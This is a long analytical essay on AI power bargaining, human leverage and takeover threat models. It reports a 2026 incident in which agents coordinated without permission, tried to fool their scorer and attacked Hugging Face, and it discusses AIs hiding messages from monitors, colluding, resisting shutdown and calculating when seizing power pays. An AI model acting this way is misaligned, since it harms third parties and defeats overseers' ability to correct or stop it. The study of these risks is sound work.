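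### Can language models use programs as promises?

Until recently, research on program equilibrium, in which each side's program reads the other's, was almost entirely theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs.

The researchers first gave models 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperated. They removed comments and replaced revealing names so that models couldn't guess the answer from them. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 88 percent. Its accuracy fell only to 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was mostly following the logic of the programs.

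This is impressive, but a treaty would need much more. If a system judged ten programs with 88 percent accuracy and its errors were independent, it would have a 72 percent chance of misreading at least one. None of the 239 programs came from a rival with a reason to hide its intentions. Models were also less accurate on programs that made some choices at random, which could be a problem for Oesterheld's simulating programs because they sometimes cooperate at random.

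In the second experiment, every player was an instance of one model, Kimi K2, and wrote its own program. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages per run. Before each new stage, players could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Each program could also read its current opponent's code during play. Some programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earned 3 points each per round, mutual defection earned 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the other player got nothing. Others collected coins on a grid, where a player gained 1 point for any coin it took, and its opponent lost 2 if the coin was the opponent's colour.

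Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told one group of players only to maximise their score, a second, cooperative group to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third, deceptive group to deceive whenever it helped. The deceptive players attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative players relied heavily on countermeasures and were the most likely to copy what the other side did.

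This gives some support to the hope that readable programs make deception less rewarding. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that a second group independently had the idea of using language models to interpret one another's programs approximately, which would remove the need for identical text or formal proofs. But the experiment guaranteed that each player's submitted program controlled its moves, which assumed away one of the hardest problems. The players could also replace their programs after every stage, so no promise had to last through a change in relative power. Kimi K2 wrote both sides' programs, so the results cannot show how well systems from different makers would understand each other.

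### Unplanned cooperation in the attack on Hugging Face

In the experiments so far, researchers set up the contest and decided which AI systems would interact. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone. But some of them found a way, without permission, to leave messages for the others, and they went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

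The main source on how the agents cooperated is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

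The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and they had already chosen to take part in something they were not supposed to do. The 90 percent figure therefore does not measure the share of all AI agents that would join such an attack.

Most of the agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for a general method of fooling the automated scorer, which would help all of them. They sought clues in Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had AI tools classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most agents had several. Of the 100, 97 were seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 were seeking shared equipment or passwords more generally. Only 25 seemed to be following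 another agent's assignment, and 21 were trying to help their peers or the group.

This case fits Hammond and colleagues' third category, collusion, because the agents cooperated where people had wanted them to work separately. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some had ethical doubts, and one refused to take part, but these doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

### What held the group together?

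The agents developed several of the tools that an agreement among AI systems would need. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work. One agent coordinated many of the others and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. After cases of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, so that others could check whether two messages came from the same sender. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. Signatures help only if recipients check them, and in at least one case an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without doing so.

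Some agents risked their own success for the group with experiments that could end their run or make their task impossible. One agent was reluctant to end its run early because it still had a very large budget, but others urged it on, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of these volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen an answer they were not supposed to have. Others had little budget left. Both groups therefore gave up less than it appears, and their sacrifices do not show that an AI power would give up something it still valued.

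The agents rarely bargained. The investigators found a few explicit trades, such as two agents agreeing to watch over each other's work, but most agents shared what they had without asking for anything in return. The investigators also noticed no free-riding, where an agent benefits from others' work without contributing. This is encouraging for cooperation within a group, but it doesn't show how the agents would have behaved if one side's gain had been the other's loss. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain much of their generosity.

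Agents with a common goal still miscoordinated. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Another gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Such a short deadline is no safeguard if the other parties need longer to read the message, even when all of them are AI systems. A waiting period between AI powers would have the same weakness if one side could choose its length.

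The group's biggest error was a shared belief that the scorer would read its members' records and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them worked for days on ways around this check. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they already had. More communication did not correct the mistake, perhaps because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and had read the same paper about the test.

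The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The investigators also did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully.

### Copies and rivals

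About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, but that is different from agents of competing companies working together. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies of one system can organise themselves without permission, but very weak evidence that systems from rival makers could reach an agreement.

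Copies of the same model can still escalate against each other. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. Two copies of Gemini reached it in one turn and finished in nine. Only the copies of GPT-5.2 avoided a spiral of escalation. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed, but the games show that copies can fight when their instructions set them against each other. At Hugging Face, nearly all the agents had the same goal. The difference between the two cases may depend more on the agents' goals than on who built them.

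To separate these explanations, researchers could give agents from different makers a common goal, and give copies of one model opposing goals that last beyond a single game. Until they do, it would be reasonable to expect an AI power's copies to cooperate readily on a shared task, but not to expect the same between powers. The copies' helpfulness might also be a weakness. Agents on the message board often took instructions from strangers whose identity they could not confirm, so a rival that learned to sound like one of the agents might have been able to give the group orders.

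## What leverage do humans hold during the transition, and how fast does it fade?

Today's AI systems need people for nearly everything. People make the chips, run the power stations, own the companies and decide which model to train next. An AI power that ignored them would soon run short of something it needed, which gives humans influence over the outcome. This influence has five main sources.

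| Source of leverage | What it depends on | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chips, electricity and factories | Few suppliers, and machines that governments can find | Hidden chips, factories that AI systems run, or algorithms that need few chips |
| Switching systems off, or refusing to build successors | Reaching every copy, and being able to live without it | Escaped copies, heavy dependence, or AI systems that do AI research |
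| Labour | Work that AI cannot yet do as well or as cheaply | More capable software and robots |
| Legal authority and property | Courts and police that people control, and AI powers with a reason to obey the law | Automated forces that obey someone else, or AI powers with nothing to fear from breaking the law |
| Support for one AI power against another | Rivals so evenly matched that human help decides the result | One rival pulling ahead, or the rivals allying |

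### Control of chips

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still stop further AI development if they came to see it as too dangerous. He imagines a ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let foreign inspectors check compliance.

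Controlling AI computing power looks feasible at the moment, because most of it is in relatively few large data centres and a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. But governments would have to act before anyone trained a dangerous model, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A country with a million AI chips could form at most 100 clusters big enough for training, but 125,000 groups of eight, any of which might run the finished model.

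Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. If A and B agreed to destroy a dangerous model, each would have to keep watching the other's small clusters as well.

Better algorithms would weaken this limit, and also make sabotage less effective, because projects would need fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates of this progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, a much wider range than Cunningham and colleagues give. After three years, work that once took 100,000 chips would take about 3,700 at the slow rate and a single chip at the fast rate. This range is too wide to predict when control of chips will stop being useful. Barnett thinks governments may find out only after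 it has happened, so he wants them to act early.

His plan also assumes that present models are not yet "catastrophically dangerous", which for him includes being able to help substantially in building a more dangerous model. Outsiders will struggle to tell when a model becomes that dangerous, and a company racing to automate its own research has little reason to announce it.

Restraining AI development is harder in a world with more powers. For now, restraint could start with a deal between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. If AI development spread to many states, or fewer states followed either country, there would be more governments to persuade. A more multipolar world might therefore give humans more AI powers to bargain with, but less ability to stop new ones from appearing.

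### The off switch

A threat to switch AI systems off works only if people would carry it out. Suppose people expect to lose 20 units by letting an AI system continue. If they would lose only 5 by switching it off, the threat is believable. Once hospitals, banks and armies rely on the system and people would lose 30 by switching it off, the threat is no longer believable, even though they could still do it. Barnett expects such dependence to grow, and he expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. He thinks the immediate losses from stopping would probably still be smaller than the danger, but easier to see.

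To shut an AI system down, people must also be able to reach every copy. Future systems might obtain their own computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist shutdown. Barnett mentions a RAND report that considered extreme responses, including setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding. An AI power might also doubt that people would do so much damage to themselves.

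Refusing to build a successor is less drastic. Few researchers can currently advance the most capable models, so other states might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. That protection ends when AI systems can do the research themselves, because an AI power would then no longer need human help to become stronger.

### Losing influence without a fight

People might never reach a moment when they decide to resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence permanently even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that these institutions cannot function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

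Labour has been a secure source of leverage so far. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, through several waves of automation. Earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work, but AI might be able to do that other work too.

This would make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it might come to resemble states that live on oil revenue and can ignore many of their citizens. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd, while automated forces would obey whoever controlled them. People could still vote, but a government would risk less by ignoring the result.

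Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 90 of them. It then grows to 1,000 units, of which people receive 180. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90 percent to 18 percent, so they have much less say in what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment, and it might feel like prosperity. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI companies then bid up the price of land, energy and food threefold, because people who spend everything on those goods can buy only two thirds of what they could before the economy grew.

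Fixing one institution can weaken another. The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would preserve people's purchasing power. But people would then rely on the state for their living just as it stopped needing them for revenue. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence governments and public opinion, which would make such taxes harder to pass.

The commentary *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* points out that the whole process might take only a handful of years, and that "gradual" is meant in contrast to a sudden takeover.

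*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing because owners of capital could stay rich without wages, as in Bostrom's account. This is a good reply to the claim that humans as a whole would lose their economic power. But by default only a small fraction of people would own much capital, so they would hold the remaining leverage.

### Firms that nobody can stop

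Competition between companies could also push people out. In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch imagines a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages their staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the others automate further. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, and with robotic factories they eventually need nothing from outside the web.

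These firms sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims threaten human survival, a shutdown would mean civil war against the firms and the people who rely on them. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The ending is the same each time because competitive pressure drives the process, so it hardly matters which company takes which step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Closing one company would therefore achieve little. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside. He also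 recommends reducing the competitive pressure, though he does not know how much would be safe.

In a faster version, automated organisations take over within about two years. The three most aggressive divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors to avoid fighting, and each fortifies its own. Humans have no part in this deal, which is negotiated coexistence backed by some deterrence.

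One objection is that a company whose AI really served its owners could be just as automated and just as profitable, and its owners could spend the profits on protecting farmland and water. Competition alone therefore does not explain why people lose everything. For that to happen, either the firms' AI systems must also have aims that nobody can read or correct, as they do in Critch's story, or loyalty to humans must make a firm less competitive.

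Even a small handicap could be enough, given time. If a careless firm gains 1 percent every month on a careful one that started at the same size, it will be 1.8 times as large after five years and about 11 times as large after twenty. A law that imposed the same checks on both would remove this advantage. In one of Critch's versions, though, some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and the stricter ones then follow or fall behind.

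### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, even though people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He adds that people act on what they believe is happening. Depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail, and people who expect AI to take away their power might revolt long before it could. Jedlička calls such an upheaval, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

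This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't settle who would win a revolt. A revolt while most soldiers are human would be very different from one ten years later, and fear of a revolt could lead a government to automate its police sooner. Jedlička treats his historical cases as aids to thought and does not expect AI to repeat them exactly.

Some optimists argue that the owners of AI companies will know what is going on and could change course if the results became obviously bad. But some AI developers already say that their technology could be catastrophic, and build it anyway because they expect a competitor to build it if they stop.

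### Can property outlast human labour?

Retired people live on savings and pensions without working, and perhaps humanity could do the same. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems might respect human property even if they could easily take it. The other American states could seize everything in Alaska, worth roughly $1 trillion, but all other owners would then wonder whether they were next, and many would stop investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to seize human property, even if they neither liked nor feared people.

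Assadi accepts that this fails if one AI system becomes so strong that it needs nobody else. He puts the chance of runaway software improvement, which might produce such a system, at 5 to 10 percent. It could also fail if AI systems coordinated so well that they had no use for property rights, or if they adopted a rule that protected only AI systems. He thinks such a rule is less likely if AI systems develop gradually inside organisations that also include people, because the division between AI and humans would then be less obvious.

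*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about superintelligence, replies that human law gives animals very little protection. People wiped out the dodo without feeling any less secure in their own homes. Whether the law protected humans would therefore depend on whether AI powers saw them as fellow owners or as something more like wildlife. Organisations that mix humans and AIs would help humans count as owners, but only while humans still did useful work in them.

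Even secure property rights might not preserve human influence. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that owning capital will not by default keep humans in charge of a competitive AI economy. One reason is that human wealth could grow more slowly than AI wealth. Suppose people own 90 percent of all assets and AI systems own the rest. If people live on part of their returns and their wealth grows by 5 percent a year, while AI systems reinvest everything and grow theirs by 10 percent, AI systems will own half after about 47 years. At growth rates of 30 and 60 percent, it takes about 11 years. Very capable systems could speed this up by legal means such as manipulative advertising, contracts with small print and lobbying.

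### Does competition destroy human values or preserve them?

People might need less leverage if AI systems ended up with values that humans recognise. The usual fear is that competition would prevent this. AI systems can copy themselves quickly, so they may compete as fiercely as bacteria do, and a system that used resources for kindness or art would lose to one that used them to grow.

One reply from biology is that plankton compete hard in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Each species has limited energy, so it cannot be good at everything, and when one becomes very common, others evolve to counter it. Competition also produced human values. Affection helps groups work together, and anger at cheats protects them from exploitation. AI systems that gained from cooperation might develop similar values, especially since language models already learn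 a great deal about human morality from their training text.

However, AI systems may not meet the conditions for this. Cooperation has the greatest benefits when the parties have roughly equal power, deal with one another repeatedly and remember how others behaved. People also follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out the consequences of every theft. A system that could work them out would not need the rule, and might cooperate only until betrayal served it better. Systems that could merge, or read one another's minds, would need trust less.

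A bigger problem is that cooperative values may not extend to humans. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would have nobody to enjoy the results. The comparison with plankton has the same weakness, because ecosystems stay diverse even though most species that ever lived are extinct. Competition might therefore preserve something like loyalty or honesty among AI powers while giving them no reason to preserve humans.

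### A small party between two large ones

Humans are unlikely to match the strongest AI powers for long, but a weak party can still matter if the strong ones are evenly balanced. Suppose AI powers A and B have strengths of 49 and 48, humans have 3, and any coalition with more than 50 controls the outcome. Any two parties can then control the outcome together but none can alone, so humans are as useful a partner as A or B. Their 3 points might come from access to chip factories or from knowing where a rival hides its data centres.

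The Shapley value measures this kind of influence. The parties join a coalition one at a time, and the party that takes the total above 50 gets credit for the win. A party's Shapley value is the share of all possible joining orders in which it gets that credit. Here, the second party to join always decides the result, and each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a value of one third.

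| Strengths of A, B and humans | Who can win | Shapley values of A, B and humans |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 48, 3 | Any two together | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 49, 1 | A with either of the others | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 52, 45, 3 | A alone | 1, 0, 0 |

Humans are as strong in the last row as in the first, but A no longer needs an ally. This kind of leverage can vanish in the few weeks it takes one AI power to pull slightly ahead, and it could return just as quickly if the lead narrowed. It also depends on the strength needed to win. If controlling the outcome took 60 points, only A and B together could win, and human support would make no difference. Humans would also have to act together, because with strengths of 49 for A, 48 for B and 3 for humans, A needs only half of the human support to reach 50.5.

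The Shapley value treats every order of joining as equally likely, but A and B don't have to compete for human support. They can ally, divide the 100 units between themselves and leave humans with nothing. If they planned to split the units 50–50, humans could try to break up the alliance by offering A 60 and keeping 40, but B could then offer A more. Any division is vulnerable to this kind of bidding unless two of the parties can bind themselves to it.

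The tools that would let AI powers A and B make a lasting peace would also let them exclude humans for good. Humans have the most leverage as a third party while A and B cannot trust each other's promises, but that is also when A and B are more likely to fight.

### Which losses can people reverse?

Barnett rates 15 developments by how hard they would be to undo.

- He considers four reversible: tampering with chip monitoring, the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and weak enforcement.
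- Six would be difficult to reverse. These are the spread of existing chips, the spread of chip-making, training across many small clusters, failed restrictions on research, society's dependence on AI, and geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China.
- Five would be almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, entirely new methods, and dangerous models that someone has built, released or allowed to run on their own.

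These are one researcher's judgments, but the pattern makes sense because governments can change their policies, while knowledge and software are easy to copy and very hard to take back.

Whether people can keep or regain other kinds of leverage depends on how long they wait to act. A law could reserve some jobs for humans, but only while enough people can still do them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that seems likely to go to AI soon, so the skills could disappear before the jobs do. Taxes could restore people's share of wealth as long as the government still answers to voters. If automated police and soldiers obey someone else, voters may have no way to regain control of the government.

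Barnett recommends first steps that are fairly cheap. Governments could require new AI chips to report their location, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and of major company decisions, which might give some warning before people lose much influence. But Barnett's measures would also give a lot of power to the governments that controlled the chips, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour would have less reason to use that power on their behalf.

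## Would AI systems include humans in their bargains or exclude them?

Two AI powers that can bind themselves to a deal could agree to leave humans with nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for several AI powers depends on the hope that some would side with humanity. If each system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity's values, a single winner would probably not be aligned, but a large population would include some systems that advocate for people.

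This protects people only if the systems do not all depend on the same alignment methods, the aligned minority keeps enough power to affect the outcome, and war among the systems is rare.

### Are many AI systems safer than one?

If each of 30 systems independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one is. But developers copy one another's methods. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that their shared methods don't work at all, and a 20 percent chance that they work half the time. Each system still has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, but the chance that at least one of the 30 is aligned falls to about 20 percent.

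One aligned system may also be too few. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humans need a "critical mass" of aligned systems but don't say how large it must be. A bigger population brings the aligned share closer to one tenth, which helps only if one tenth is enough. If humans need at least one system in 20 to be aligned, they have an 88 percent chance of getting that from 20 systems and a 98 percent chance from 100. If they need at least one in six, they would do better with a few AI powers than with many, because their chance falls from 47 percent with six systems to 18 percent with 30 and almost zero with 300.

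Humans might die as bystanders in a war between AI powers. A single winner exposes humanity to one large risk, after which the result is known, but with many powers the risk may return every year. If the annual chance of a war that kills everyone is 2 percent, humans have a 13 percent chance of surviving a century. At 3 percent a year, the chance is below 5 percent, which is worse than the one-time gamble on a single winner. The argument for many powers therefore depends on a lasting peace whose terms include humans.

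### Would misaligned AIs ally against humans?

Some people hope to stay safe among misaligned AIs by playing them off against one another. For example, developers might have one AI supervise another and reward the supervisor for reporting bad behaviour. If the AIs' goals differ from ours, they probably also differ from one another's, so the AIs would have no loyalty to each other.

Critics of this plan reply that AIs could conspire without loyalty to one another, as long as they can bargain with each other more easily than with people. They might agree to merge their values in a successor, a deal humans could not safely join without a way to check the successor's values. The AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text or code. Even without messages, two excellent reasoners might expect to reach the same decision in the same situation, so each could treat its own choice to conspire as evidence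 that the other would too.

That last possibility is the most speculative, since agents can share a theory of rational choice and still apply it differently. But the critics' main point doesn't depend on it. If two AIs can exchange a thousand proposals in the time it takes humans to answer one, the final terms will mostly reflect what the AIs asked for, and humans could lose out even if neither AI wishes them harm.

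Defenders of the plan answer that most AIs will be partly aligned, and that their goals will have human interests in common. Suppose ten equally strong AIs control 90 units. Each values a unit spent on its own project at 1, a unit spent on human welfare at 0.2, and a unit spent on another AI's project at 0. If they split the units evenly, each AI spends 9 on its own project and gets a value of 9. If they spend all 90 on human welfare, each gets a value of 18. Every AI therefore prefers spending everything on human welfare to an even split, even though it values a unit spent on its own project five times as much.

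This result may not hold if a small group can overpower the rest and take everything. If six of the ten can do so, each gets 15, and they would still prefer to spend it all on human welfare. If three can, each gets 30 and they have no reason to share. A coalition around human interests is therefore more plausible when many AIs are fairly equal in power than when two or three dominate. The argument also assumes that the AIs care about the same thing when they care about people, which a few words about "human welfare" in their training would not guarantee.

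There is some historical evidence for both views. Colonial powers often fought one another, and some Native American peoples apparently did better than others partly because of which power they allied with. But few colonised peoples ended up better off by playing their colonisers against each other.

Developers could also leave an AI little chance to plot by having it answer each request separately, with no memory of the last one and no knowledge of who is asking. This could work for a tool that checks medical treatment plans. However, companies also want agents that work for days and remember what they are doing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to work alone.

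### Three kinds of seat at the table

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a bargain that leaves humans out. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each rely on a superintelligent AI, and both AIs are secretly misaligned. The AIs propose that the two governments end their arms race by replacing both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce a peace treaty. The experts who approve the plan depend on advice from the same AIs. The AIs have actually agreed to divide the future between themselves, roughly according to their power, and Consensus-1 later kills almost everyone.

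In the other ending, the American developers slow down and build an AI that is loyal to people. This AI also negotiates with a misaligned Chinese system, but humanity survives. The scenario is fiction and doesn't show that either ending is likely, but it helps separate three ways a bargain could include humans.

Humans could be a party to a bargain between AI systems. They would need to understand the terms, check whether the AIs were keeping them, and be able to respond to a breach. The governments in the first ending sign a treaty but can do none of these things.

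An AI could represent humans instead. It could keep up with negotiations that people are too slow to follow, but people would have to know that it was acting in their interests, and it would need enough power for the other AIs to take its demands into account.

The third possibility is that AIs protect humans who have neither power nor a representative, either because they care a little about people or because removing them would be too much trouble. The second motive can protect very little. If an AI is certain to win a war that would use up 1 of its 100 units of resources, it has no selfish reason to leave humans more than that 1 unit. If the resource were land, humans might keep only 1 percent, but 8 billion people would occupy about 4 percent of the Earth's land even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre. So even if a peaceful deal exists, it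 might not leave enough for everyone to live on.

### Why humans and AIs might fail to agree

Humans have more to bargain with while the two sides are closer in strength. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to this case. He argues that AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with humanity's would be more likely to go to war with humans than states are with one another.

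One reason is that the two sides may disagree so widely about who would win that no division satisfies both.

Goldstein argues that such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of military victory. Nobody has fought an AI before, biological weapons would not affect it, and it might analyse the same evidence very differently from a human general. People may also think of AI as a mere tool and assume that they cannot lose. If a war would destroy 20 of 100 units, they would expect fighting to leave them with 80, so they would offer the AI at most 20.

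Growing AI power causes a second problem, the preventive attack. Goldstein adds that some of the things humans and AIs would most want to negotiate about are sources of power. Agreeing to keep an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it. Even a compromise would shift some power, so either side may fear that accepting one will lead to worse terms later.

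A war could also be hard to limit. States often spare one another's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. States can form that expectation from borders and past practice, but humans and AIs have no such history.

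Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and setting clearer equivalents between human and AI assets. People could give AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publish a list that names, for each human city, the computing cluster they would destroy if AIs destroyed that city. These ideas partly conflict with his suggestion that people make it harder for AIs to act together, because an AI state would give its members something to lose but also a government that could coordinate them.

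### Would legal rights change the game?

A peace treaty may be too ambitious as a first agreement between humans and AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose starting with ordinary business, by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already do. They justify these rights on grounds of human safety, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

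Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which an AI belongs to its developer. The developer has a strong incentive to shut down or retrain a misaligned system, and the system has an incentive to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown and retraining as human "attacks" because, from the AI's point of view, they end the pursuit of its goal. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

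| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1000 instead of the 3000 it would get if neither attacked. The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs could produce a different game.

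Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be deleted would not be enough either. Suppose humans still make the AI work mostly for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1500 and they get 3500. The AI then prefers obeying to going to war, which would give it 1000, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3000. This keeps the peace, but oddly, if humans became kinder and left the AI alone, it would gain by attacking them.

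The arrangement is also fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, humans would have to transfer more than 1000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than the 3000 they could get by ignoring the AI. Humans would also profit from withdrawing the right later, so the AI has little reason to rely on it.

Trade differs because both sides gain from it. Humans might give an AI computing power in exchange for a new medicine, and a court could enforce the contract. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, because the destroyed side couldn't sue. But many small trades can make peace worth more than an attack. If trade adds 500 a year to each side's payoff from peace, after ten years peace is worth 8000 to each, compared with 5000 for a successful surprise attack.

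This makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. With these numbers, an AI that is certain humans will attack still does better by attacking, but it prefers peace if it thinks humans are more than 25 percent likely to be peaceful. Rights therefore help only if each side has some reason to expect the other to be peaceful.

The argument also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep a comparative advantage even if AIs become better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 10 repairs, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 1 repair. The AI could do 10 units of research in the time each repair takes, so it would gain by giving a person 5 units for doing one. But it might gain more by taking the land and electricity that support that person and using them to run another copy of itself. Comparative advantage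 therefore gives an AI a reason to trade with people, but not a reason to leave them the resources they live on.

The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. With several AI powers, trade would also make the AIs useful to one another, so they might need human customers less. As with property rights, they could write rules that cover only themselves.

### When would an AI gain by seizing power?

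*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI would prefer to remove human control. The AI earns a reward *r* in each period that it operates. If it cooperates, people may shut it down permanently in each period, with probability *p*. If it seizes power, it loses *C* once and misses that period's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterwards.

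The AI also values later rewards less, counting a reward one period away as γ times the same reward now, where γ is below 1. Over all periods, cooperation is then worth *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)) and seizing power is worth γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*.

If *r* is 1, γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period, cooperation is worth about 50 and control is worth 99 before subtracting *C*. The AI then gains by seizing power if *C* is less than about 49. If the AI is less patient, with γ at 0.9, and the chance of shutdown is 10 percent, it gains only if *C* is less than about 3.7. The incentive disappears when the AI is impatient enough or *C* is large enough, so Saklakov's formula supports a narrower claim than his statement that almost any misaligned AI would have an incentive to take control.

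By the same formula, if people could credibly promise to reduce the chance of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period, cooperation would be worth about 91 to the patient AI, and it would seize power only if *C* were below 8. If they could credibly promise never to shut it down, it would prefer to cooperate even if *C* were zero, because it would still lose one period's reward by seizing power. These results assume that the AI earns no more after a takeover than before. An AI that wanted human resources for its own project would have a further reason to attack.

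Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. Suppose instead that failure leaves the AI with nothing and that *C* is 1. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent, the patient AI would attack with at least a 52 percent chance of success. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1 percent, it would need about a 93 percent chance of success. Security and promises of restraint therefore support each other, though people may find it hard to promise never to use an off switch they keep for their own safety.

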